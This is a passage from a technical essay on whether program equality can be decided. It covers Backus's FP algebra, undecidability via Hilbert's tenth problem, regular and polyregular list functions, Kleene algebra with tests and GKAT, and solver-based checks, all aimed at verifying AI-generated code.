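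One remedy is to add laws. The two versions of `total` needed an extra law about doubling a sum, and a law about remainders would help with the polynomial above. Perhaps a long enough list would cover every case.

FP programs without while or recursion always finish, so a computer can find any difference between two of them by running both on one input after another. Every object other than ⊥ is a finite string of characters, so the computer can go through them in order of length. Some runs give ⊥, but in these programs it always marks a failure rather than an endless run, so the computer can recognise it.

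No list of sound laws that a program could write out is complete for these programs, even if the list is infinite and includes induction and any amount of number theory. With a complete list, a search through all derivations would eventually find a proof for any two equal programs. A computer could then decide equality by alternating between this search and the search for a distinguishing input, but no such decision procedure exists. No such list can be complete for the whole of FP either, since it would have to cover these programs too.

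For any particular list of laws, one can even describe a pair of equal programs that the laws cannot prove equal. The pair comes from a Turing machine that has access to its own description, which is possible for any program. The machine computes its own polynomial, which has a root exactly if the machine halts, and forms the programs f and g for it. It then searches for a proof of f ≡ g from the listed laws and halts if it finds one.

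If the machine found a proof that f ≡ g, it would halt, so its polynomial would have a root and f would differ from g. The laws would then have proved a false equation, which is impossible if they are sound. So the machine searches forever, its polynomial has no root, and f and g are equal, but the laws can't prove it. If f ≡ g is added as a new law, the same construction gives another such pair for the longer list.

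Backus said that his list was not exhaustive, and it follows that nobody could complete it. He also hoped for canonical forms, but no algorithm can compute finite normal forms for all FP programs, or even for all those without loops, because such an algorithm would decide equality.

### Complete rules for running programs

FP does have a well-known completeness result, presented in *Completeness of rewrite rules and rewrite strategies for FP* (Halpern, Williams and Wimmers, 1990). Completeness here means having enough rules to run programs by rewriting them, not enough laws to prove every pair of equal programs equal.

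The two versions of `total` illustrate the difference. Applied to ⟨3, 4⟩, they evaluate like this:

```
((bu × 2)∘/+):⟨3, 4⟩              (/+∘α(bu × 2)):⟨3, 4⟩
→ (bu × 2):(/+:⟨3, 4⟩)            → /+:(α(bu × 2):⟨3, 4⟩)
→ (bu × 2):7                      → /+:⟨6, 8⟩
→ 14                              → 14
```

If the language lacked a rule for insert, both computations would get stuck before they reached 14. With enough rules, a computation can get from a program and its input to the right result, but it covers only that input. Proving the programs equal for every list of numbers requires induction and can't be done by evaluation alone.

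In *Good Rewrite Strategies for FP* (1986), which the 1990 article absorbed, Halpern, Williams and Wimmers ask what it means for a language like FP to have "enough" rewrite rules. They had already shown that an extended FP had enough by one standard, and they add two stronger standards that it also meets. They then consider the order in which a machine should apply the rules, since having the right rules doesn't help if the machine keeps applying the wrong one.

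Evaluation order matters because the language studied was FP84, the successor to FP. As McJones explains, FP84 dropped the rule that a sequence containing ⊥ is itself ⊥. For example, suppose run simulates a machine that never halts. The value of 1:⟨5, run:0⟩ is ⊥ in Backus's original FP but 5 in FP84, because the selector 1 doesn't use the second element. Evaluating run:0 first would never finish, so a good strategy avoids such evaluations and here applies the rule for the selector, which gives 5 at once.

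These results make it possible to run programs reliably, which helps in the search for inputs on which two programs differ. But they give no general way to confirm that two programs are equal, and the undecidability proofs show that no set of evaluation rules could. The survey *Rewrite Systems* notes that rewriting in general is as powerful as a Turing machine. Rewriting may therefore go on forever, so a machine can't always compare two expressions by reducing them to normal form.

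Some smaller systems do allow this comparison. Statman (2021), in *Products in a Category with Only One Object*, gives seven rewrite rules for Cartesian monoids without the fixed points that he used to simulate Turing machines. Every sequence of rewrites ends, and equal expressions always end in the same normal form. In FP notation, swapping the two halves of a pair twice simplifies as follows:

```
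[2, 1]∘[2, 1]  →  [2∘[2, 1], 1∘[2, 1]]  →  [1, 2]  →  id
```

FP itself allows the last step only on pairs. In Statman's system, the laws are also as strong as they could be. Declaring two expressions with different normal forms equal would imply that the two selectors are equal, and then that all expressions are.

### Using the laws anyway

Undecidability doesn't make an existing proof less valid. The laws are sound, so a derivation that uses them correctly proves two programs equal on every input, including inputs that no test would reach. A machine can check the derivation line by line, whether a person, a search program or a language model found it, provided that the derivation also includes proofs that the laws' conditions hold.

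If a proof search fails, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the programs are equal. The programs may differ, the laws may be too weak, or the search may have stopped just before finding a proof. Even for programs without loops, there is no way to compute in advance how long a parallel search through inputs would have to run. If one could calculate from the text of two programs how large an input might be needed to tell them apart, one could decide equality by trying all inputs up to that size.

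A checker for FP would thus need three possible answers: a proof that the programs are equal, an input on which they differ, or no result within the time allowed. Only the proof would let a reviewer skip reading the new program. The undecidability theorems guarantee that some pairs will end without a result, but they don't determine how often this happens with ordinary code. Few people write programs to test whether the lengths of two lists solve a polynomial equation, so a sound checker that handled only common patterns might still save reviewers a lot of reading. But it would not settle every pair, as the proposed checker is meant to. That would require restricting both loops and arithmetic in the language.

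## List-processing forms with decidable equality

A language can rearrange data without loops or arithmetic, and FP programs do a lot of rearranging. Backus's matrix multiplication program rearranges rows and columns in its first three steps and multiplies only in the fourth. Some languages that mainly rearrange data, using forms very close to Backus's, have decidable equality.

### Programs that rearrange pairs

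The smallest such language keeps only composition, pairing, the selectors 1 and 2, and id. Its algebra is the free Cartesian monoid, for which Statman gives seven rewrite rules. He lists nine names under which people have rediscovered the idea, and FP is one of them. In FP notation, the rules are:

```
(1)  1∘[f, g]     →  f
(2)  2∘[f, g]     →  g
(3)  [f, g]∘h     →  [f∘h, g∘h]
(4)  id∘f         →  f
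(5)  f∘id         →  f
(6)  [1∘f, 2∘f]   →  f
(7)  [1, 2]       →  id
```

The earlier example of swapping the halves of a pair twice uses rule 3, then rules 2 and 1, and finally rule 7. For a less obvious case, suppose that the reviewed program turns ⟨a, ⟨b, c⟩⟩ into ⟨⟨a, b⟩, c⟩, and that the generated program does the same job by a detour:

```
reviewed     [[1, 1∘2], 2∘2]
generated    M∘R∘M

Def M ≡ [[2∘2, 1∘2], 1]
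Def R ≡ [1∘1, [2∘1, 2]]
```

M reverses the order of the three items, R regroups them, and M reverses them again. The rules reduce R∘M to [2∘2, [1∘2, 1]]. Composing M with that gives the reviewed program, [[1, 1∘2], 2∘2].

Every normal form is a tree whose branches are pairs. Each leaf is a string of 1s and 2s that gives the path to some piece of the input, with id as the empty path. To decide whether two programs are equal, a machine reduces both to normal form and compares the trees. If the trees match, the programs are equal. Statman proves that if the trees differ, composing both programs with the same further programs, before and after, can turn one into the selector 1 and the other into the selector 2. These selectors give different results on any pair with unequal halves, so the original programs must differ.

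Normal forms can be very large. The program [id, id] duplicates its input, and composing n copies of it gives a tree with 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. A checker can avoid this growth by storing identical parts only once, which reduces the same tree to 20 branch nodes and one leaf. In general, the checker can run each program once on a symbolic input and record at most one new node per operation, so the comparison takes time roughly proportional to the length of the programs.

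Only rules 3, 4 and 5 of the seven hold for all programs in Backus's FP. The seven rules assume that every value is a pair, which can be true of endless streams, where one half might be the items in odd positions and the other half the rest. FP's objects also include atoms and longer sequences. On ⟨A, B, C⟩, the program [1, 2] gives ⟨A, B⟩, while id gives all three elements. On the atom 7, [1, 2] gives ⊥, because Williams defines selectors to give ⊥ on anything but a long enough sequence. Rule 7 therefore fails, and so does rule 6, which becomes rule 7 when f is id. Rules 1 and 2 are Backus's selector law, which fails whenever the discarded part gives ⊥.

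Adding types to FP solves this problem. FP is untyped, and *The Algebra of Functional Programs* (Backus, 1981) describes its programs as functions from a single set of objects into itself. If each program instead declares the shape of its input, such as an atom paired with a pair of atoms, and the language rejects any program that selects from something other than a pair, then no accepted program gives ⊥ and all seven rules hold. Comparing normal forms still decides equality, because two different trees give different outputs on an input with a different atom in every position.

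Finding programs is harder than comparing them. A tool might be given f and g and have to find a program x such that x∘f∘x ≡ g. Statman notes that no algorithm can always tell whether equations with unknowns have a solution in quasiproduct monoids, which are closely related to Cartesian monoids but don't require every value to be a pair. He does show how to decide the narrower question of whether a given program in these monoids is a composition of programs from a finite set. A tool that fills gaps in programs would have to solve equations with unknowns, whereas a checker for finished programs would not.

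A system with only pairs is too limited for most work because it has no lists of unknown length and no way to choose between alternatives. Unrestricted recursion would help with lists, but Statman showed that adding fixed points makes even this small system Turing complete.

### Adding lists and choices

*Regular and First-order List Functions* (Bojańczyk, Daviaud and Krishna, 2018) adds lists without adding recursion. Its types are built from one-element sets using disjoint unions (an A or a B), products (an A and a B) and lists (any number of A's). The alphabet is then a union of 26 one-element sets, a word is a list of letters, and a text is a list of words. A list can be any length, but its type fixes how deeply it is nested, a limit that FP's objects don't have.

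The programs start from constants and a few basic functions:

- Projections take one half of a pair, and coprojections mark a value as belonging to one side of a union.
- Append puts an element at the front of a list. Co-append splits a list into its first element and the rest.
- Reverse turns a list around.
- Flat joins a list of lists into one list.
- Block cuts a list with two kinds of elements into runs of the same kind, so that ⟨a, b, 7, 4, a⟩ becomes ⟨⟨a, b⟩, ⟨7, 4⟩, ⟨a⟩⟩.
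- Distribute turns "either an A or a B, together with a C" into "either an A with a C, or a B with a C". It is not the same as Backus's distl.

Four combinators build larger programs. Composition, pairing and map are Backus's composition, construction and apply-to-all. The fourth, disjoint union, joins a function f on A's and a function g on B's into one function that accepts either. It also makes conditions possible. To choose between two programs based on a test, a program pairs the test's answer with the input x, uses distribute to turn this pair into "yes, with x" or "no, with x", and then uses a disjoint union to run the right program on x. Bojańczyk and colleagues write that the whole system fits in "one screenful of Haskell code".

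Co-append returns a special marker when given an empty list. Unlike FP's ⊥, the marker is an ordinary value that appears in the type, so the next program must handle it. Every program therefore returns a value on every input of its type, and laws such as 1∘[f, g] ≡ f hold without conditions.

Filtering shows how the parts work together. Suppose we want to remove the digits from a list of letters and digits. One function wraps a letter in a list of its own, and another replaces a digit with the empty list φ. Their disjoint union accepts both letters and digits, so map can apply it to every element, and flat then joins the results:

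```
start    ⟨a, 7, b, b, 4⟩
map      ⟨⟨a⟩, φ, ⟨b⟩, ⟨b⟩, φ⟩
flat     ⟨a, b, b⟩
```

Bojańczyk and colleagues use similar constructions to pair each element of a list with its successor, split a list at separators, and measure a list's length up to a fixed limit.

The programs described so far are the first-order list functions. None of them can determine whether a list has an even number of elements. The larger class of regular list functions can, because it adds running products over any finite group, which is a finite set with a reversible way of combining its elements. For example, in the group of "even" and "odd", running products turn ⟨odd, odd, odd, odd⟩ into ⟨odd, even, odd, even⟩. A program can use this alternating pattern to keep every other element of a list.

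### How a machine decides equality

The regular list functions are exactly those that a two-way finite-state machine can compute, once we write nested lists as strings with brackets and commas. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, moves back and forth over its input without changing it, and writes its output from left to right. Eitan Gurari proved in 1982 that equality is decidable for deterministic machines of this kind.

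To see why an algorithm is possible, suppose that two machines P and Q give different outputs for some input. Unless one output continues the other, there is a position at which P and Q write different letters. Finding such a difference means finding an input and a moment in each machine's run, such that both machines have written the same number of letters before those moments and write different letters next.

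The search needs little memory, even though the input may be long. A machine that visited the same cell twice in the same state would loop forever, so it visits each cell at most as many times as it has states. The search can build the input letter by letter, guess the complete list of visits that P and Q make to each letter, and check that the lists for neighbouring letters are consistent. It also guesses which visits come before the chosen moments, and keeps a running total of the letters P has written in those visits minus the letters Q has written. If this total is 0 at the end, the two moments lie at the same position in the two outputs.

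The search is thus a finite-state machine with one counter. Known algorithms decide whether such a machine can reach a given state with its counter at 0. If it can, the path gives the reviewer an input on which the two programs differ. Otherwise, the programs are equal. For example, this method would confirm that removing digits from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then removing digits.

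According to *Equivalence of finite-valued streaming string transducers is decidable* (2019), deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete for deterministic two-way machines. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The input here is the machines, and translating a program with many composed steps may produce large ones, though short programs could still be quick to compare.

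### Which parts of FP fit

There are two simple ways to show that a function is not regular. The first is to show that its output length grows faster than linearly with the input, which is impossible for a regular function. The second is to find a property that a finite-state machine can check on the function's outputs, but for which no finite-state machine can check which inputs lead to outputs with that property. This is also impossible for a regular function, and Bojańczyk (2018), in *Polyregular functions*, proves that it is impossible for the polyregular functions, a larger class whose output may grow polynomially. The second method therefore shows that a function is in neither class.

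FP's equality test, eq, does not meet this condition. A finite-state machine can easily check whether a result is T, so if eq met the condition, a finite-state machine could also recognise all pairs of identical lists. But there are 2ⁿ lists of n bits, and once n is large enough, a machine with a fixed number of states has too few to record which list it has read. Rereading the list doesn't help, because the machine cannot mark its place.

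These tests and the constructions above sort Backus's forms and built-in functions as follows:

| Part of FP | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Composition, construction, apply-to-all, constant, binary-to-unary | Yes |
| Condition | Yes, if the test fits |
| Selectors, tl, null, not, reverse, apndl | Yes, with a marker in place of ⊥ |
| eq | Only on finite types, such as single letters |
| length | Up to a fixed limit, or as a tally |
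| + | On numbers of fixed size, or on tallies |
| −, ×, ÷ | Only on numbers of fixed size |
| distl, distr | Only if the repeated item has a finite type |
| trans | Not in general |
| Insert | Only in special cases |
| While, recursive definitions | No |

A tally represents a number by a list of that many identical marks. Adding two tallies only requires joining the lists. Multiplying them gives a list whose length is the product, which is too long for a regular function to produce but not for a polyregular one. Neither class can subtract tallies, because the difference is empty exactly when the second tally is at least as long as the first, and a finite-state machine can't compare the lengths of arbitrarily long lists. So neither class contains the programs used to reduce Hilbert's tenth problem to a question about equality, since those programs had to test whether a polynomial is 0.

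Fixed-size numbers are different because every function between finite types is a first-order list function, including multiplication of 64-bit integers. But equality is decidable here only in principle, because the general construction treats each combination of inputs as a separate case, and there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit integers.

Functional programmers call insert "fold", and Bojańczyk describes the polyregular functions as allowing map but not fold. One reason is that fold can make the output grow exponentially. Let f take a pair ⟨x, y⟩ of lists and return two copies of y joined together. Then /f, applied to n lists, returns 2ⁿ⁻¹ copies of the last one. Flat and the running products over finite groups are special cases of insert that do not cause exponential growth.

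### Backus's matrix program

The functions distr, distl and trans are among the parts of FP that do not fit in the regular class. Backus's matrix multiplication program uses all three, so it is outside that class even before it does any arithmetic, and even if every matrix entry is a single bit.

The matrix multiplication program pairs each row of the first matrix with each column of the second. If the first matrix has m rows of one bit each and the second has one row of m bits, the program turns 2m entries into m² pairs. For m = 1,000, it turns 2,000 bits into a million pairs. For two square matrices with n rows, it turns 2n² entries into 2n³. In both cases, the output grows faster than linearly with the input. A program that skipped the pairs would not avoid this growth in the first example, because the product itself has m² entries.

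The polyregular functions allow this much growth, but the program is not polyregular either. Suppose that the first matrix is a single row of n bits, the second is a single column of n bits, and arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The result is then one bit, which a finite-state machine can check. Any two different rows give different results when multiplied by a column that has a 1 in one place where the rows differ and 0 everywhere else. A machine that reads the row first would therefore have to store all of it, and no finite-state machine can do that for every n.

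The obstacle is the layout of the data. Backus uses trans to pair the row with the column, and no polyregular function can pair up two separate lists of arbitrary length. If the input were already a list of pairs, each holding a bit of the row and the corresponding bit of the column, the inner product modulo 2 would be regular, because the program could multiply each pair and track whether the sum is even or odd.

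### Where decidability becomes an open question

Polyregular functions have several equivalent definitions. One of them uses a small programming language whose loops run over the positions of the input. This program, in Python style, is typical:

```python
for x in positions:
    for y in positions:
        if x == y:
            write(capital(letter[y]))
        else:
            write(letter[y])
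```

The function copies its input once for each letter and capitalises a different letter in each copy, so abc becomes AbcaBcabC. Programs in this language can compare positions, look at letters and store truth values, but they can't store numbers or lists, and their loops always end. The language can express distl, for example, by looping over the list and copying the repeated item at every step.

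As of November 2026, it was still an open problem whether equality of polyregular functions is decidable. Trying inputs one after another will eventually reveal any difference between two functions, as it does for FP programs without loops, but nobody has found a method that confirms equality whenever two functions are equal.

Equality becomes undecidable if the programs can take functions as input. Bojańczyk, Fabiański and Stefański (2026) prove this in *Polyregular equivalence is undecidable in higher-order types*, using a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can fill some n × n square so that touching edges match and two opposite corners hold prescribed tiles. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. For any such set, there is a program that takes a size n and a function assigning a tile to each position,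 checks the corners and all neighbouring tiles, and returns true if the arrangement is valid. No valid tiling exists exactly when this program is equal to one that always returns false.

The proof doesn't apply to FP-style programs, whose inputs are data. It would matter to a reviewer comparing library routines that take a function as an argument. A program can use such routines internally without the proof applying to it, as long as the whole program only maps strings to strings. Bojańczyk and colleagues hope that equality is decidable in that case.

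The same paper cites an older result that equality is undecidable for programs that may return any of several outputs, even for very simple finite-state machines that read their input once from left to right. The decision procedure for regular functions therefore depends on each input having only one correct output.

### A complete set of laws for rational functions

All these decision procedures except the one for pairs use machines rather than the algebraic laws Backus hoped for. *The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (Bojańczyk, Lewandowski and Michno, November 2026) comes closest to his hope. It gives a sound and complete set of equations for the rational functions, a smaller class than the regular ones. A finite-state machine can compute a rational function while writing its output in the order of the input, although what it writes may depend on later letters.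 For example, putting a # in front of a string if its length is odd is rational, but reversing a string is not.

The language for these functions is the list language from 2018 with several parts removed. Its axioms come in 16 groups and include some familiar laws, such as Backus's α(f∘g) ≡ αf∘αg and the law that wrapping a list in another list and then flattening it gives back the original list. If two programs in the language compute the same function, one can be turned into the other by applying these axioms step by step.

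Valentin Redko proved in 1964 that no finite set of equations is complete for regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Dexter Kozen later found a finite complete system that also uses two rules of the form "if this holds, then that holds". The system for rational functions has no such rules. It has finitely many axioms, each standing for a family of equations, one for every choice of types.

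The proof starts with programs that keep no state and only replace parts of the input with fixed strings. Two of these can look different and still be equal. For example, one might write ab for every item in a list and then a final a, while the other writes an a first and then ba for every item. For three items, both give abababa. Bojańczyk and colleagues show that this kind of shift is the only non-obvious way two such programs can be equal, and that an algorithm can compare them in polynomial time. They then show that any two rational programs reduce to programs of this simple kind if one first annotates the input with suitable information. Most of the proof consists of deriving every step of this reduction from the equations.

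The new result shows that every pair of equal rational functions has a proof by equations, which even a very simple checker could go through line by line. It doesn't extend the range of programs that a machine can compare, because equality of rational functions was already decidable. As a check on the paper's own proof, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translated the results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found several errors in the appendix. Most were easy to fix, but one required adding an axiom about grouping the elements of a list into consecutive pairs, because the original axioms were incomplete.

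The language leaves out a lot of FP. It has no construction, because [f, g] uses its input twice and a rational function can't copy its input. It can't swap the halves of a pair either, since it would have to output the second half first. It therefore can't express Backus's law [f, g]∘h ≡ [f∘h, g∘h] or the program that swaps a pair twice. Adding duplication and reversal would give all the regular functions. Bojańczyk and colleagues see no fundamental reason why those should lack a complete set of equations, but expect that finding one will take substantial new ideas. For polyregular functions, a well-behaved set of this kind would settle the open problem about equality.

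Completeness also covers only equations between fully written programs. Backus's laws contain variables such as f and g that stand for any program, and he wanted to prove more laws of this kind. Nobody knows whether the axioms, which also contain such variables, are enough to prove every true equation with variables, or whether any algorithm can decide which of these equations are true.

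## Decidable equality for control flow and for limited arithmetic

The list languages exclude general loops and nearly all arithmetic, and most programs need at least one of the two. A checker can instead allow ordinary while loops if it ignores what the individual statements do. It can allow more arithmetic if the programs have no loops, or only very simple ones.

### Statements as opaque symbols

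The program `if b then e else f` is equal to `if not b then f else e`, whatever b, e and f stand for. Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence*, calls two programs propositionally equivalent if they agree under every possible meaning of their basic tests and actions. His main example is a pair of programs that visit the nodes of a binary tree from left to right. In Python, one of them has three loops:

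```python
while node is not None:
    stack.append(node)
    node = node.left
while stack:
    node = stack.pop()
    visit(node)
    node = node.right
    while node is not None:
        stack.append(node)
        node = node.left
```

The other has a single loop:

```python
while node is not None or stack:
    if node is not None:
        stack.append(node)
        node = node.left
    else:
        node = stack.pop()
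        visit(node)
        node = node.right
```

Write b for the test on `node`, c for the test on `stack`, f for the two lines that go left and g for the three lines that visit a node. The programs then have these shapes:

```
while b do f; while c do (g; while b do f)
while (b or c) do (if b then f else g)
```

These are equal for all b, c, f and g, so the proof needs no facts about trees or stacks.

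Kleene algebra with tests, or KAT, is an algebra for proving such equations. Kozen developed it in the 1990s by adding tests to Kleene algebra, his system of laws for regular expressions. In *Kleene Algebra* (2025), a test is an assertion that must hold before the program can continue. The notation is short:

- ef runs e and then f.
- e + f runs either e or f, and nothing determines which.
- e* runs e any number of times, including none.
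- A test b continues if b is true and fails otherwise, and b̄ means "not b".
- 1 does nothing, and 0 always fails.

In this notation, `if b then e else f` is be + b̄f. Only one branch can pass its test, so the free choice has just one possible outcome. `while b do e` is (be)*b̄, because b must be true before each iteration and false at the end.

Programmers take it for granted that they can unroll a loop by one round. In KAT this has a short proof:

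```
while b do e
= (be)*b̄
= (1 + be(be)*)b̄              a repetition is nothing, or one round and more
= b̄ + be(be)*b̄                multiply out
= b(e(be)*b̄) + b̄1             reorder
= if b then (e; while b do e) else skip
```

Unrolling then helps to prove that a loop followed by a copy of itself is equal to the loop alone:

```
(be)*b̄(be)*b̄
= (be)*b̄(b̄ + be(be)*b̄)        unroll the copy
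= (be)*(b̄b̄ + b̄be(be)*b̄)       multiply out
= (be)*b̄                      because b̄b̄ = b̄ and b̄b = 0
```

KAT's finitely many laws are sound and complete for propositional equivalence, so they prove exactly the equivalences that hold by control flow alone. Kozen's two conditional rules serve as induction for loops. Backus wanted his algebra to support algebraic proofs of this kind.

### How a machine compares control flow

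Instead of searching for such proofs, a machine can turn each program into a finite automaton whose states are places in the program. In each state, the truth values of the tests determine whether the program stops, fails, or performs an action and moves to another state. Since the actions are opaque, any test may come out either way after any action.

An equivalence checker can show that `while b do p` equals its unrolled version, `if b then (p; while b do p)`, by comparing their states. The loop has one state, s. If b is true, it performs p and returns to s, and otherwise it stops. The unrolled program starts in state u and moves to state v after the first p. From v, it behaves like the loop, returning to v after each p. The checker first compares s with u. Both stop if b is false and perform p if b is true, which leads to the pair s and v. These states also match, and performing p leads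 back to the same pair. No unchecked pairs remain, so the programs are equal.

This method is especially fast for guarded KAT, or GKAT, which restricts choice and repetition to `if` and `while`. Smolka, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests*, show that a GKAT program with n actions needs an automaton with at most n + 1 states. For a fixed number of tests, deciding equality takes time nearly linear in the length of the programs. Deciding equality in full KAT is PSPACE-complete, because free choices can put an automaton in many possible states at once.

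The number of tests matters because each state has a case for every combination of truth values, so 20 tests give 1,048,576 cases per state. If the number of tests is unlimited, deciding equality in GKAT is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution, for which all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. In *Outrunning Big KATs*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed in practice by grouping combinations into formulas that they pass to a solver.

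GKAT normally treats an endless loop like a failure, as FP does with ⊥, so `while true do p` equals `while true do q` for any p and q. This convention is unsuitable for a web server, whose main loop is supposed to run forever, because a loop that answers requests would count as equal to one that deletes files. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small change to their algorithm makes it compare the actions of endless runs too. A reviewer of server code would need this stricter version.

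### What opaque actions leave out

If two programs are equal for every meaning of their actions, they are equal for the actual one. Smolka and colleagues use this to justify moving a shared step out of a conditional:

```
if x < 0 then (x := 0 - x; x := 2 * x) else x := 2 * x
(if x < 0 then x := 0 - x else skip); x := 2 * x
```

The equation holds for any final step, so it holds for doubling. Zakharyaschev and Zakharov, in *On the equivalence-checking problem for polysemantic models of sequential programs*, describe this as approximating a language by a simpler model, and trace the approach to Aleksei Lyapunov and Yuri Yanov. Programs that are equal in the simpler model are also equal in the language, but the converse does not hold.

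For example, "add 1, add 1" and "add 2" are different in GKAT. If a stands for adding 1 and d for adding 2, the first program is aa and the second is d. GKAT has no rule relating a to d, and the programs would behave differently if a meant "ring a bell" and d meant "do nothing". Even `x := x + 1` and `x := 1 + x` are different unless a preliminary step gives them the same symbol. The check can't match the two versions of `total` either, because their equality depends on how doubling and addition interact. GKAT therefore decides its own notion of equality, but for ordinary code it is a sound check and not a complete one.

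One can add some of the missing facts and keep equality decidable. If d is another name for aa, for example, one can replace every d with aa before the comparison. According to Kappé, equality in Kleene algebra also stays decidable when the added facts state that some sequence of steps can never succeed, such as setting x to 0 and then passing the test x = 1.

Facts about which operations can be reordered can make equality undecidable. Programmers often swap two assignments to different variables, which amounts to adding an equation ab = ba. Whether equality in Kleene algebra remains decidable with such equations was an open question for almost 30 years, until Stepan Kuznetsov showed in 2023 that it does not. Azevedo de Amorim, Zhang and Gaboardi (2024) proved this independently in *Kleene algebra with commutativity conditions is undecidable*, even for a weaker algebra without the induction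 rules. They encode two-counter machines, which can simulate any Turing machine by adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from two whole numbers and testing them for zero. For each machine and input, they construct an inequality that holds if the machine accepts the input and fails if the machine rejects it. No algorithm can tell these two cases apart for all machines.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Kleene Algebra with Transitive Commutativity Conditions*, have since found the exact boundary. Equality is decidable if and only if commuting is transitive, which means that whenever a commutes with b and b commutes with c, a also commutes with c. Three ordinary assignments violate this condition:

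```
a:  x := x + 1
b:  y := y + 1
c:  x := 2 * x
```

Both a and c commute with b, which changes a different variable. But a and c do not commute with each other, since starting from x = 3, a followed by c gives 8, while c followed by a gives 7.

A symbol that commutes with everything is powerful because it can serve as a counter. Describing the runs of a Turing machine requires comparing the same position on two successive tapes, which a finite automaton can't do if the tapes are long. Xu and colleagues add a symbol b that can move anywhere. On the first tape, their expression pairs each symbol with two b's up to a chosen position and with one b after it. On the second tape, it uses no b's up to a chosen position and one per symbol after it. The total number of b's equals the number of other symbols exactly when the two positions are the same. If all symbols commute, only the number of times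 each one occurs matters, and comparing these numbers is a decidable problem of linear arithmetic.

These results apply to algebras with free choice, and equality may be easier to decide for programs without it. *An efficient equivalence-checking algorithm for a model of programs* (Podymov, 2015) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a propositional model with any set of facts of the forms ab = ba and ab = b. The second form covers an assignment that the next one overwrites, such as x := 1 followed by x := 2. Programs in the closely related models of Zakharyaschev and Zakharov are deterministic, so test results always determine the next step. This suggests that swapping independent assignments need not make equality undecidable for ordinary code. Kappé still lists the general question of adding facts to GKAT as open.

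*Well structured program equivalence is highly undecidable* (Goldblatt and Jackson, 2011) does not contradict these decidability results, because it concerns a logic whose formulas can also express that a program has no effect in the current state. The programs in that logic are built from sequencing, `if` and `while` over opaque actions, and are nearly the same as GKAT programs. With four actions called north, east, south and west, a formula can require that going once around a square always leads back to the start. Such requirements force the states to form an infinite grid, and further formulas can then describe a tiling of it. Deciding which formulas are always true is even harder than the halting problem.

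The fast algorithm for GKAT is consistent with this because it decides whether a single equation holds for every meaning of the actions, whereas Goldblatt and Jackson's formulas can express what follows from equations assumed to hold in every reachable state. A reviewer can therefore compare two programs with opaque actions, but can't expect an algorithm to handle every list of assumptions about those actions.

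### Control flow that GKAT cannot express

GKAT also lacks some control flow that programmers use. The following loop repeats p until a run of p leaves the truth value of t unchanged:

```python
while True:
    before = t()
    p()
    if t() == before:
        break
```

Without the variable `before` or the `break`, no combination of `if`, `while` and sequencing does this for opaque t and p. One could add a new operator for this kind of loop, but ten Cate and Kappé (2024) prove in *Algebras for Deterministic Computation Are Inherently Incomplete* that no finite set of such operators can express every deterministic pattern of control flow. "Incomplete" in the title refers to missing programs, not missing laws. KAT can express all these patterns, but only by using free choice in programs whose overall behaviour is deterministic.

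A short list of control operators for AI-written code will therefore always exclude some control flow. A code model could work around this with an extra variable, since Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that `if`, `while` and variables are enough for any control flow. But the checker would then need facts about that variable, which opaque actions don't provide. GKAT can also be extended with `break` and `goto`, and equality remains decidable, but some familiar laws fail. For example, a loop whose body contains `break` no longer unrolls in the usual way, because the unrolled copy of the body is outside the loop.

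### Arithmetic that solvers can decide

If programs have no loops, a checker can account for the meaning of arithmetic. The simplest case is arithmetic on numbers of fixed size, such as 32-bit integers, which wrap around to the other end of their range when a result is too large. Two such inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A solver avoids trying every combination by translating the programs into logic.

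Suppose the reviewed program computes x + x, and the generated program shifts the bits of x one place to the left. The solver represents x by 32 unknown bits, x₀ to x₃₁, starting with the lowest. Addition works as it does on paper. At position i, the adder combines the bits xᵢ and xᵢ with a carry cᵢ:

- The result bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. Since xᵢ occurs twice, the result bit is simply cᵢ.
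- The next carry is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. It is therefore xᵢ.

So the result has x₀ at position 1, x₁ at position 2 and so on, with 0 at position 0, as in the shifted number. The solver can prove this differently. It receives a formula that is true when at least one of the 32 result bits differs, and it searches for values of x₀ to x₃₁ that satisfy the formula. It tries a value for one bit, works out what follows, and backtracks after a contradiction, recording the combination that caused it to avoid repeating it. If no solution exists, the programs are equal; otherwise, the solution gives the reviewer an input on which they differ.

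This always works in principle, but multiplication can make it slow. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers involves 1,024 products of single bits, and the solver has to account for how they add up.

For whole numbers of any size, a checker can use linear arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants but not multiplication of two variables. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger proved that an algorithm can decide every statement in this language. Here are two ways to find the larger of two numbers:

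```python
def larger(x, y):
    return x if x > y else y

def larger2(x, y):
    d = x - y
    return y + d if d > 0 else y
```

Each function has two branches, so there are four combinations. If x > y and x − y > 0, the results are x and y + (x − y), which are equal. If neither condition holds, both results are y. The other two combinations are impossible, because x > y and x − y > 0 mean the same thing. The functions are therefore equal on all whole numbers.

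They are not equal on 32-bit integers. If x is 2,147,483,647 and y is −1, x − y wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so `larger2` returns −1. A checker has to use the arithmetic of the machine that will run the program, or it may certify a program that fails there.

Adding loops to linear arithmetic can make program equality undecidable, since a two-counter machine needs only a loop, adding and subtracting 1, and a test for zero. But equality stays decidable for some programs with loops if they can't test the numbers they compute. *Register automata with linear arithmetic* (2017) covers programs that read a list of fractions once from start to finish and store a fixed number of values. They may compare some of these values and do linear arithmetic with others. Equality is decidable for these programs if they are deterministic.

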